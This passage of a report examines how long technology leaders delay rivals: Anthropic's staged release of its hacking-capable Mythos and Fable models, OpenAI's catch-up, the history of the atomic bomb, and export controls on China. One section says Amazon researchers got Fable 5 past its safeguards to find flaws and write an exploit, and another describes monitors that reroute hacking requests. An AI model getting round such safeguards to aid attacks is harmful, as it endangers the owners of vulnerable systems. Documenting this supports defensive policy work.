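Anthropic sent some of the 530 reports unchecked, at the projects' request. Only one in seven of the 530 had led to a known fix, though that share was bound to rise because many reports were recent and a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. But some volunteers could not keep up and asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, so more time would have helped their projects more than a better model.

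It is harder to say how much of the progress came from Mythos Preview itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Epoch AI also notes that spending on the search had jumped and that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. The model's advantage was much clearer in writing exploits, which also helped defenders because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

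People still had to check the results. Palo Alto Networks, a security company using Mythos Preview alongside other models, at first had a false-alarm rate of about 30 percent, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

### How soon others caught up

Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with hacking skills similar to those of Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three.

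That comparison made the two models look closer than they were, because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI found that the newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts and could also complete a second simulation that no model had solved before. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the general trend in writing exploits (likely range three to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If OpenAI stayed about three months ahead of the trend, it would reach Mythos Preview's level around August, four months after the announcement.

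OpenAI's later model GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matched Mythos Preview on a test of exploits against a browser component, scoring 73.5 percent to 74.2 percent, according to OpenAI figures quoted in Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*.

Defenders kept their head start even after OpenAI caught up, because OpenAI also limited access. It trained a special version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved defenders. In OpenAI's own test, that version completed 95 percent of advanced security requests, while the ordinary model completed only 1.5 percent. Open-weight models are more useful to attackers because users can remove the safeguards, but in 2026 these models were several months behind the best closed models at hacking. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that their progress had made restrictions on Mythos pointless. But thousands of known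 flaws were still unfixed, so even a few months were useful to defenders.

Defenders also need users to install the fixes. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. A fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so finding more flaws can briefly make users less safe if updates reach them slowly.

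### From restricted access to general release

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. The programme had reached about 200 organisations, but Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and volunteers would probably need the most advanced security tools.

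A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Vetted defenders got Claude Mythos 5, which was the same model with fewer safeguards. Separate AI systems monitored requests to Fable 5, and when they detected hacking, risky biology or distillation, an older and weaker model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic was now releasing particular abilities in stages, rather than the whole model.

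The general release came nine weeks after the first announcement. Software companies usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, so they still had almost four weeks to fix even the flaws reported on 7 April. Whether the release shortened the defenders' head start therefore depended on the safeguards. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way round them, although AISI had made some progress towards one.

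Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including its rivals', could do all of this. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time.

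If Anthropic's tests were right, attackers could get most of what the order withheld from other sources, while the order cut defenders off from the stronger Mythos 5 for two weeks or more. A government can change the schedule of a staged release even when the leader has planned it carefully.

### The costs of holding back

A company loses sales when it restricts a model, and if the model is general-purpose, the restriction also blocks harmless uses. Engineers and scientists outside Project Glasswing waited nine weeks for a model of this class because of its hacking ability. Fable 5's safeguards then kept most biology questions from reaching the model, including those from ordinary medical research. Competitors that have fewer scruples or weaker models can win those customers in the meantime.

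Restricting release also makes it harder for outsiders to check what the leader reports. Confidentiality agreements prevented Glasswing partners from publishing their findings until Anthropic relaxed the agreements in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. The confusion over two versions of Mythos Preview lasted for weeks partly because so few people could test the model. When more people have access, they can also expose faults in the safeguards, as Amazon did in its report on Fable 5.

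The danger is greater if a leader tells nobody what it has. Its staff, or a thief who stole the model, could then use an ability that others have had no chance to prepare for. Toner's adaptation buffer begins only once defenders know about the ability. To warn them, the leader has to reveal that the ability exists, and its rivals then learn that it is worth pursuing. The Mythos Preview announcement probably helped defenders more than it helped OpenAI, which released GPT-5.5 so soon afterwards that it must have already done most of the work.

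## Why delays usually end, and when they last

OpenAI and Anthropic were working towards similar hacking abilities at the same time, as competitors in a technology often do. A leader gains little by hiding its results from a rival that is already doing similar work. Even a follower that starts well behind can rediscover what the leader knows, find another way to build the technology, or put in more effort. Some delays have still lasted decades, mostly because the technology required skills that are hard to pass on or because the follower gave up.

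### Rediscovery

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that an invention becomes almost inevitable once a society has the knowledge it requires.

Robert Merton's *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) describes 264 such cases, which he studied with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and 34 had more. About a fifth of the cases fell within a single year, but about a third spanned ten years or more, so a secret that somebody is bound to rediscover can still last a long time.

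Neither list includes discoveries that people made only once, so neither can show how common rediscovery is. In *Little Science, Big Science*, Derek de Solla Price (1963) suggested a way to estimate it. If a thousand blindfolded men each reach for one of a thousand apples, then on average about 368 apples are reached for by no one, 368 by one man, and 264 by two or more. The averages for two, three and four men are 184, 61 and 15, close to Merton's 179, 51 and 17.

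If discovery works like this, people make about 42 percent of discoveries more than once. The figure is probably higher for discoveries kept secret, because scientists usually stop looking for something once a colleague has published it but keep looking if the colleague hasn't.

Rediscovery can also speed up suddenly when another discovery makes the idea easier to think of. Before physicists learned that uranium nuclei can split, a process called fission, only Szilard, in 1933, and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, in 1934, are known to have thought of a neutron chain reaction. After the news of fission spread, three more physicists thought of it within about a week. Szilard had kept his secret well, but he had no control over the German chemist Otto Hahn, whose published discovery of fission made the idea obvious.

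The discovery of fission shows how long scientists can miss an obvious idea. Fermi's team split uranium in 1934 but thought it had made new, heavier elements. Ida Noddack proposed that year, without proof, that the nuclei were breaking apart, but other scientists took four more years to accept this.

Ord's history of the wartime bomb programmes makes it possible to check which countries found the main ideas without help.

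| Idea | Found it alone | Missed it or found it late |
|---|---|---|
| A uranium bomb needs fast neutrons | Britain, Soviet Union | United States, until the British explained it two years later; apparently Germany |
| Plutonium can fuel a bomb | United States (May 1940), Germany (July 1940), Britain (early 1941) | Soviet Union, until its spies reported it in 1943 |
| A reactor works better with uranium lumps in a lattice | United States (July 1939) | Soviet Union, until 1943; Germany, until February 1945 |
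| Graphite is a good moderator | United States, Soviet Union | Britain, until the Americans corrected it; Germany |

Every programme missed something important. Even the Americans spent two years on the idea of a slow-neutron bomb, which would have blown itself apart before much of the uranium could react. The countries found the idea in question in 8 of the 15 cases in the table, so a given rival had roughly an even chance of missing it for years.

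That is much less encouraging for a leader with several rivals than for a leader with one. If three rivals search independently and each has an even chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is seven in eight. The others may then learn from that one.

Historians can date both the secret and the public discovery of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without agreeing on a secret key beforehand. James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a second in 1974.

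Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the principle and Williamson's method in 1976, without knowing of GCHQ's work. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found Cocks's method the following year. GCHQ had been about six years ahead on the principle, but less than four on Cocks's method and two on Williamson's. It made little use of its lead and said nothing publicly until 1997, when the technique was already protecting purchases on the internet.

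### Other routes to the same technology

A follower doesn't have to take the leader's route. Ord draws the path to the first atomic bombs as a diagram of steps, some of which every programme needed and some of which were alternatives. In simplified form, a country needed all of the following:

- The basic science, meaning fission and the chain reaction.
- A government willing to pay for an enormous project.
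- Natural uranium.
- Either a uranium-235 bomb or a plutonium bomb.

The uranium-235 bomb was fairly easy to design, but producing its fuel took a huge industrial effort. Engineers could separate the isotopes with centrifuges, with magnets, or by pushing uranium gas through porous barriers. The plutonium bomb needed a reactor moderated by graphite or heavy water, a chemical plant to extract the plutonium, and the much harder implosion design.

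When every step of a project is necessary and a team works on them in parallel, the project takes as long as the slowest step, but a team that can choose between alternative routes needs only as long as the quickest one takes. **Blocking one route therefore delays a follower by at most the extra time the next quickest route takes**, provided the follower can switch without losing time.

Suppose a battery company could develop a lithium cell in three years or a sodium cell in four. If the leader cuts off its lithium at the start, the company can switch to sodium and finish one year late, even if the ban lasts twenty years. The leader can cause a longer delay by waiting. If it imposes the ban after the company has spent two years working only on lithium, the company needs four more years to develop the sodium cell and finishes three years late. The company can protect itself by working on both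 cells from the start, but this costs more.

In the Manhattan Project, the United States pursued both uranium and plutonium bombs and, according to Ord, finished the first of each within three days of the other. An enemy that had stopped the plutonium work would probably have delayed the first American weapon by days or weeks. It would have done more damage by leaving the United States with only the uranium route, which cost about three times as much and produced fewer bombs.

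A leader gains the full delay only by blocking something that every route needs. Natural uranium was the only such physical input for the bomb, so Groves's attempt to corner it made sense. But the routes needed very different amounts. A heavy-water reactor could run on one or two tonnes, about as much as the Soviet programme had in 1943, when it began building heavy-water plants.

Alternative routes also force a leader to control more and more goods. China cannot buy the best lithography machines, so its factories use older ones to make advanced chips. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimated that China's several hundred older machines could print millions of high-end dies in 2026, and called for limits on buying and upgrading these machines too. Lind and Mastanduno found that CoCom's controls also grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect.

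The older machines do not solve China's shortage of memory, however, so more dies do not yet mean many more finished chips.

### Gas centrifuges

A follower may eventually take a route that the leader tried and abandoned. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall, leaving more uranium-235 near the centre. American, British and Soviet engineers all tried to build one during the Second World War and gave up. The Americans spent 27 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget on gaseous diffusion, which uses porous barriers.

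After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made the centrifuge work, and it turned out to be about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord stresses how modest the improvements were. The new machine stood on a needle, magnets held it upright and spun it, and loose bearings with dampers let it wobble without breaking. Engineers had used all these techniques before. The wartime teams had settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted its details.

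Centrifuges made the spread of nuclear weapons much harder to prevent. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (R. Scott Kemp, 2014) examined centrifuge development in twenty countries. Most of the programmes succeeded, and most of the successful ones had no foreign help. A small team with ordinary machine tools could build a simple centrifuge, and a small plant is easy to hide because it uses little electricity. Kemp concludes that governments cannot rely on export controls to keep a determined state from enriching uranium, and should pay more attention to why states want the bomb.

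The best-known centrifuge programmes used foreign designs, but that doesn't contradict him. It shows only that getting a design from abroad was quicker or more convenient than developing one. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs from a European company, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya. Libya's failure is harder to explain if centrifuge technology is easy. It bought complete machines and ordered parts for thousands more, but never got an enrichment plant running. Small teams succeeded in countries with good engineers, and Libya had too few good engineers to use what it bought.

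### Greater effort

A rival that loses access to the leader's technology may also spend more on its own research. How much more would it have to spend to cancel the delay?

In the battery example, halving diffusion raises the follower's catch-up time after a halt from 12 months to 16.3. To get back to 12 months, the follower has to multiply its own research by some factor, k. In the catch-up formula, halving δ doubles the term 1/δ, so the logarithm has to halve. That happens when

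1 + u/(2k) = √(1 + u)

where u is the original ratio of diffusion to own research. Solving for k gives

k = (1 + √(1 + u))/2

When u is 3.92, k is 1.61, so the follower needs 61 percent more research. It would need nearly two and a half times as much to offset a complete end to diffusion.

If the leader keeps moving, the follower needs a much larger increase in its own research. It needs 5 points a month to stay six months behind, and halving diffusion takes away about 2 of them. To replace those 2 points, it has to raise that research from 1 point a month to 3.

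These figures are increases in research speed, and spending may have to rise by much more. Gan assumes that an AI laboratory needs four times the compute to double its research speed. On that assumption, 61 percent faster research takes 2.6 times the compute, and tripling the speed takes nine times. A rival short of chips would find either increase very difficult.

### Did American controls make Chinese firms do more research?

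China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before the 2022 export controls. A 2006 government plan set this goal, and the equipment maker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Han, Jiang and Mei find that China's dependence on American technology peaked around 2009. To show that controls spur research, a study therefore has to separate their effect from a rise in research that had already begun.

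The most careful study, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines an older rule. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 before it took effect. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

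The restrictions cut the affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States by 89.5 percent and from the whole world by 55.4 percent, so other countries made up only part of the loss. But compared with the other firms, their research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Their Chinese suppliers' patent applications for the restricted technologies more than quadrupled. The effects grew over time.

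The comparison is good but imperfect, because officials decided what to drop based on military usefulness, American export volumes and whether other countries sold the same goods. Beijing might have given more help to firms in the militarily useful fields even without the rule. That help is less likely to explain the response because the response came mainly from private firms, though they get subsidies too.

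A 49 percent rise in research spending would cancel most of the delay in the battery example if research speed rose in proportion to spending. The catch-up time would be 12.6 months instead of 16.3. If speed rose only with the square root of spending, as Gan assumes for compute, the catch-up time would be 14.4 months. Some delay would remain in both cases.

A study by Wang, Li and Wang, published in *Science* in September 2026, examined Chinese firms that the United States had added to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, between 2010 and 2022. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu, the firms' patents cited 72.3 percent more scientific papers after listing. Among firms that already published research, papers in international journals rose by 85.2 percent. The firms most dependent on American technology reacted most strongly.

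The firms could still read published research after the US government stopped them from buying American equipment. Much of what they did was therefore still diffusion, but the knowledge came from scientists around the world instead of from American suppliers. Huxiu also reports that listing hampered the firms' operations in the short term, and that in 2021 publicly traded American companies still produced five times as much international research as Chinese ones. The US government tends to list firms that are advancing quickly, so part of the rise might have happened anyway.

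A third study, by Liu Lanjian's team at Chang'an University, covers nearly 1,000 Chinese high-technology companies from 2010 to 2020. According to the South China Morning Post's *US sanctions boost China’s R&D investment and output in some hi-tech fields*, the team attributed a 57.6 percent rise in patent applications to American sanctions, but also found that innovation became significantly more expensive. Companies that have to reinvent technology they used to buy can file many patents without getting closer to the frontier.

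Other economists have found instead that sanctioned firms produced fewer and weaker patents, mainly because they collaborated less. Tariffs also seem to reduce research. *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) finds that Chinese firms more exposed to American tariffs filed fewer patents. This fits with the results on export controls, because a tariff takes customers away from Chinese firms, while an export control gives Chinese suppliers customers who used to buy American products.

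Much weaker evidence comes from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, whose findings TechRadar reported in September 2026 (Hale, *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, 2026). The bank counted 229 companies that went public on Shanghai's STAR Market between 2022 and 2026, and found that the share working to remove foreign chokepoints rose from under 10 percent to about 20 percent (24 Канал, *Санкції США мали неочікувано корисний ефект для Китаю, показують дані Morgan Stanley*, 2026). The count has no comparison group, and Chinese regulators influence which companies may list, so it shows where China is directing money but not what the controls caused.

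Some of China's shift toward relying on its own science began a generation ago. Chinese scientists produced 1 percent of the science behind Chinese patents in 2000 and 26 percent by 2025, according to *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026). Their share passed that of American scientists in 2021, a year before the chip controls began.

The controls have probably made Chinese firms do more research, and CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reaches the same conclusion about chips. The extra research is much less likely to have cancelled the delay already. Patents measure research activity rather than its results, and Huawei still produces only a tiny fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does.

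### Skills that documents do not carry

Delays last longer when the follower lacks practical skill. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American bomb designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers said their work depended on judgement that took years to learn, because neither theory nor computer programs could fully predict how a new design would behave. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped working and training successors, the skill could die out, and a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb even if it had the old documents.

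Britain's bomb gives some idea of how long this can take. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, including William Penney, who led the British project. The United States cut off cooperation in 1946. In January 1947 Britain decided to build a bomb, and it tested one in October 1952, 69 months later. The Americans had needed about half as long once Groves took charge. But Britain also had far less money, so missing skills explain only part of the difference.

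Even the original maker can lose a skill. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a classified material called Fogbank to refurbish warheads for its submarine missiles. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of how to make it, and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. The new material failed at first. Engineers then worked out that the old process had depended on an impurity that their cleaner process removed. The original workers had never realised this. Relearning the process delayed the refurbishment by about a year.

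The Fogbank case supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that documents are not enough, but it also shows that a capable organisation can recover a lost skill fairly quickly. The need for tacit knowledge is therefore more likely to prolong a delay than to make it permanent.

### Weapons that are harder to copy

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become harder to copy because they have become more complex. Before the First World War, Germany could match HMS *Dreadnought* within three years because its shipyards and steelworks already had most of the necessary skills. A modern fighter has far more parts that affect one another, and a small fault in any of them can ruin its performance. Fighter software grew from roughly 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of the late 1950s to 1.7 million in the F-22.

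China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the F-22, and the first ones flew with Russian engines because China's own were not good enough. That is a long delay for a country with a large budget and very active spies, but it still ended. The United States stopped building F-22s in 2011, and China now has more J-20s than the United States has F-22s.

Reynolds (2024), in *Leapfrogs and Shortcuts*, reaches a similar conclusion from three cases in which China illegally obtained American military technology between the 1980s and the early 2010s. She uses a landscape model from evolutionary biology, in which height represents performance and position represents a project's mix of money, time, skill and risk. She finds that theft changed this mix, saving China time and money in exchange for more risk, but that no amount of risk made the copies perform as well as the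 American originals.

Three cases is a small sample, and all three are thefts that the Americans discovered. The most successful thefts may still be secret. Matching the original is also a demanding standard, since a slightly worse weapon can be good enough if a country can build more of it. Even so, Reynolds's result fits the idea that diffusion slows near the frontier.

Complexity protects chipmaking equipment better than it protects trained AI models. A lithography machine is at least as hard to copy as a fighter jet, and Chinese engineers have been trying for years. A trained model may be just as complicated, but someone who steals it can run it without understanding how it works.

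### When the follower gives up

A delay becomes prevention if the follower stops trying before it succeeds. Several governments have given up work towards a nuclear weapon:

- Sweden studied bomb designs from 1945 and made considerable progress, but signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. A bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces.
- South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s, when it feared that American troops would leave. Washington threatened the alliance, and in 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium.
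- Taiwan stopped in 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist defected to the United States and Washington made Taiwan shut down its research reactor.
- Brazil announced in 1987 that it could enrich uranium. Three years later its president closed a shaft that the military had dug for a nuclear test. Civilian governments had replaced military ones in both Brazil and Argentina, and the two countries then set up a joint inspection agency.

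Brazil gave up after mastering the hardest step, which is the clearest sign that ability was not the deciding factor. In South Korea and Taiwan, denial worked alongside a security relationship that both governments valued more than a bomb. Blocking the French plant closed South Korea's quickest route and gave Washington time to make its case.

Long programmes have more chances to end this way. In *Botching the Bomb*, Jacques Hymans (2012) finds that all seven countries that started a dedicated bomb project before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Hymans blames bad management, especially by dictators who interfered with their scientists. Kemp's small teams are compatible with this explanation, because a good workshop can build a centrifuge, but a whole weapons programme depends on the government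 that runs it. Tighter export controls and inspections probably slowed the later projects as well.

A simple calculation shows when slowing a programme helps to stop it. Suppose a government has a 5 percent chance of giving up its programme in any year, and a tactic that frightens or angers the government halves that chance.

| Case | Years needed | Yearly chance of giving up | Chance of finishing |
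|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 7 | 5% | 70% |
| Two-year delay | 9 | 5% | 63% |
| Two-year delay, more determined government | 9 | 2.5% | 80% |
| Ten-year delay | 17 | 5% | 42% |
| Ten-year delay, more determined government | 17 | 2.5% | 65% |

A short delay that hardens the rival's resolve makes the rival more likely to get the bomb than if the leader had done nothing. On these numbers, the tactic has to double the length of the programme, from seven years to about 14, to avoid raising that likelihood. The raid on Osirak may have made an Iraqi bomb more likely, since it turned a vague interest into a serious programme. A leader does better if it can slow the work while making the rival feel less need for it, as the United States did with South Korea.

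So a government usually loses its drive because its situation changes. It may gain a protector it trusts, face a less threatening rival, get new leaders, or find a better use for the money. A bomb programme is especially exposed to such changes because it costs money for years and produces nothing useful until the end. With advanced chips and AI, by contrast, companies can sell each improvement along the way, and an inferior product still finds buyers when the best one is unavailable. China's goal of self-sufficiency in chips has lasted 20 years and survived a change of leader, and FDD describes it as longstanding Communist Party doctrine. A technology leader that hopes to delay China until it loses interest would probably have to wait a very long time.

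## Estimating how much time was gained

The time a delaying tactic gains is the difference between the date the follower reached a capability and the date it would have reached it if the leader had left it alone. Historians can look up the first date, but nobody can observe the second, so every estimate of a delay depends on what is substituted for it. For the Soviet bomb, four plausible substitutes give very different answers.

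| Substitute for the missing date | First Soviet test without interference | Implied delay |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet government's 1946 schedule | January 1948 | 20 months |
| The 34 months from Groves's appointment to the Trinity test, counted from August 1945 | June 1948 | 14 months |
| The average length of bomb projects begun before 1970 | August 1952 | Minus 3 years |
| The CIA's forecast of September 1948 | Mid-1953 | Minus 4 years |

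The figures are negative because the average and the CIA's forecast are bad substitutes for an estimate of what would have happened without interference, not because cornering the uranium helped Stalin. The average mixes countries with very different resources. The CIA was trying to predict what would actually happen, given whatever the Americans were doing to slow the Soviets down.

### Four methods and their weaknesses

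Expert judgment is quick and often the only method available during a race, but experts may have a stake in the answer. In the late 1940s, the US Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, perhaps afraid of becoming obsolete, expected one later. Gordin notes that both could find data to support their view.

Comparison with similar programmes works if there are enough of them, but in 1945 the only two were the American programme, which had built a bomb, and the German one, which had failed. Even the length of the American project depends on the start date chosen. The table uses 34 months, but Gordin counts three and a half years, which would cut the implied delay from 14 months to six. No country has since built a bomb faster than the Americans did, which also suggests that 14 months is too high, although the Soviets had a stolen design to copy.

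Government records opened later can show which shortage delayed which step, as Kurchatov's view of the German uranium did. They are the best evidence for most historical cases, but they usually become available decades after the leader needed them. They also show only what people did, so a historian still has to judge what they would have done without the shortage.

Mathematical models give an immediate estimate and make their assumptions visible, but a simple trend line can be badly wrong. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend in one index of AI performance and projected that open-weight models would match closed ones on that date. On that date, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on a related index from the same testing company. Dborin's average gap across 18 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) had stayed flat at just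 under five months, and was a better predictor than the trend line.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

Almost all American forecasters of the 1940s expected the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb later than it did, even though their job was easier than most. They had to consider only one rival and one technology, which their own country had already built.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Implied date |
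|---|---|---|---|
| General Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at normal peacetime effort | 1952 to 1955 |
| Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950 to 1965 |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the work was completely secret | 1960 to 1965 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years | 1947 |
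| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, wartime head of the Chicago reactor laboratory | 1948 | At least 4 years, and possibly not before 1970 | 1952 or later |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Only Vandenberg guessed too early, and within six months he too was estimating about five years. The CIA made its forecast 11 months before the test, yet its most probable date was almost four years late. Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and later admitted that this had been a bad guess.

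### Why the best-informed people guessed too high

Groves knew more about building a bomb than anyone, and his estimates were among the highest. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, traces them to conversations with the companies that had built his factories. In May 1945 Groves telephoned G. W. Read of DuPont, which had built the plutonium plant at Hanford. Read judged Soviet workers by an ammonia plant DuPont had built in Moscow, where he said they had let machinery "pound itself to death". He thought the Soviets would not live long enough to copy Hanford, even with the blueprints.

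Other executives gave shorter estimates at a government meeting on 1 June. DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, said the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford if they had the basic plans. George Bucher of Westinghouse thought they would need at least three years, with German help, to build a plant that separated uranium with magnets. James Rafferty of Union Carbide estimated at least ten years for a gaseous-diffusion plant.

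Carpenter was nearly right. Soviet spies supplied basic plans, and the Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb four years later. A follower needs only one route that works, so Rafferty's ten-year estimate should have mattered little. But Groves became more confident in his long estimate with each speaker. In June 1948 he told magazine readers that the Soviets would need at least a decade even if the United States had sent them every blueprint. He added that the blueprints for the uranium plants at Oak Ridge alone would weigh more than 230 tons. Groves assumed the Soviets would do everything the way the Americans had, a mistake Houghton calls mirror-imaging.

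Gordin is kinder to Groves, and points out that the obstacles Groves listed were the ones that slowed the Soviets most. They were short of uranium, and their industry was in ruins. Groves failed to foresee how far Stalin would go to overcome these obstacles, by sacrificing the needs of an impoverished population and seizing factories in Central and Eastern Europe.

The physicists came closer because they had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought highly of them. They were also lucky, because most didn't know about the uranium monopoly, which would have raised their estimates, or the spying, which would have lowered them. Groves knew about both, but apparently took only the uranium into account. People who have finished a hard project also remember everything that went wrong, which may be another reason they expect others to take so long.

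### How "five years" kept moving

Somebody who said "five years" in 1945 should have said "three years" in 1947 and "one year" in 1949, unless they had learned something new. Gordin finds that people instead kept saying "five years", which gradually came to mean five years from whenever they were speaking. Even the CIA's two dates fit this pattern, since mid-1950 was about five years after the first American bombs and mid-1953 was about five years after the CIA made the forecast.

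Forecasters could easily agree on a number because few of them said whether "having a bomb" meant a first test, a stockpile or some other milestone. Two people could both say "five years" and mean dates several years apart. The forecasters' agreement was reassuring, but it was poor evidence because they had reached the same number for different and sometimes contradictory reasons.

The Americans did much better in 1964, when they announced China's first nuclear test a few weeks in advance, but by then they were forecasting a single, imminent event.

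### How analysts measure the lag in AI

Outsiders can test an AI model as soon as its developer releases it, so they can measure the calendar lag directly. They usually take the follower's best model, find its score, and look up when one of the leader's models first reached that score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on a general index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months. The best public closed model by then scored 368.

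The estimated lag depends on which day the analyst counts from. It was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot had already launched the model on 23 October. The lag was 52 days if counted from the launch.

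Two models rarely have the same score, so some analysts draw trend lines through the best models on each side and measure the distance between the lines. This smooths out the jumps but can miss a real change of pace. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, applied both methods to Kimi K3 in July. On Epoch AI's general index, comparing it with the models nearest in score gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, while the trend lines gave 6.1 months.

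The newsletter also projected that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. This lag differs from the time Chinese developers would need to catch up after a halt, because during the lag they can keep learning from newer American models.

Combining many benchmarks into one score takes some statistics. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty d, and assumes that

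chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − d)))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times higher. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

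Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) instead compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. By this measure, open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so at any moment they can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can.

Estimates of the lag tend to be higher for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. It matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that its successor, GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI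 published that result, which is based on its hacking index of about 15 benchmarks.

| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight and best public closed models, general index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
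| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | 8 |

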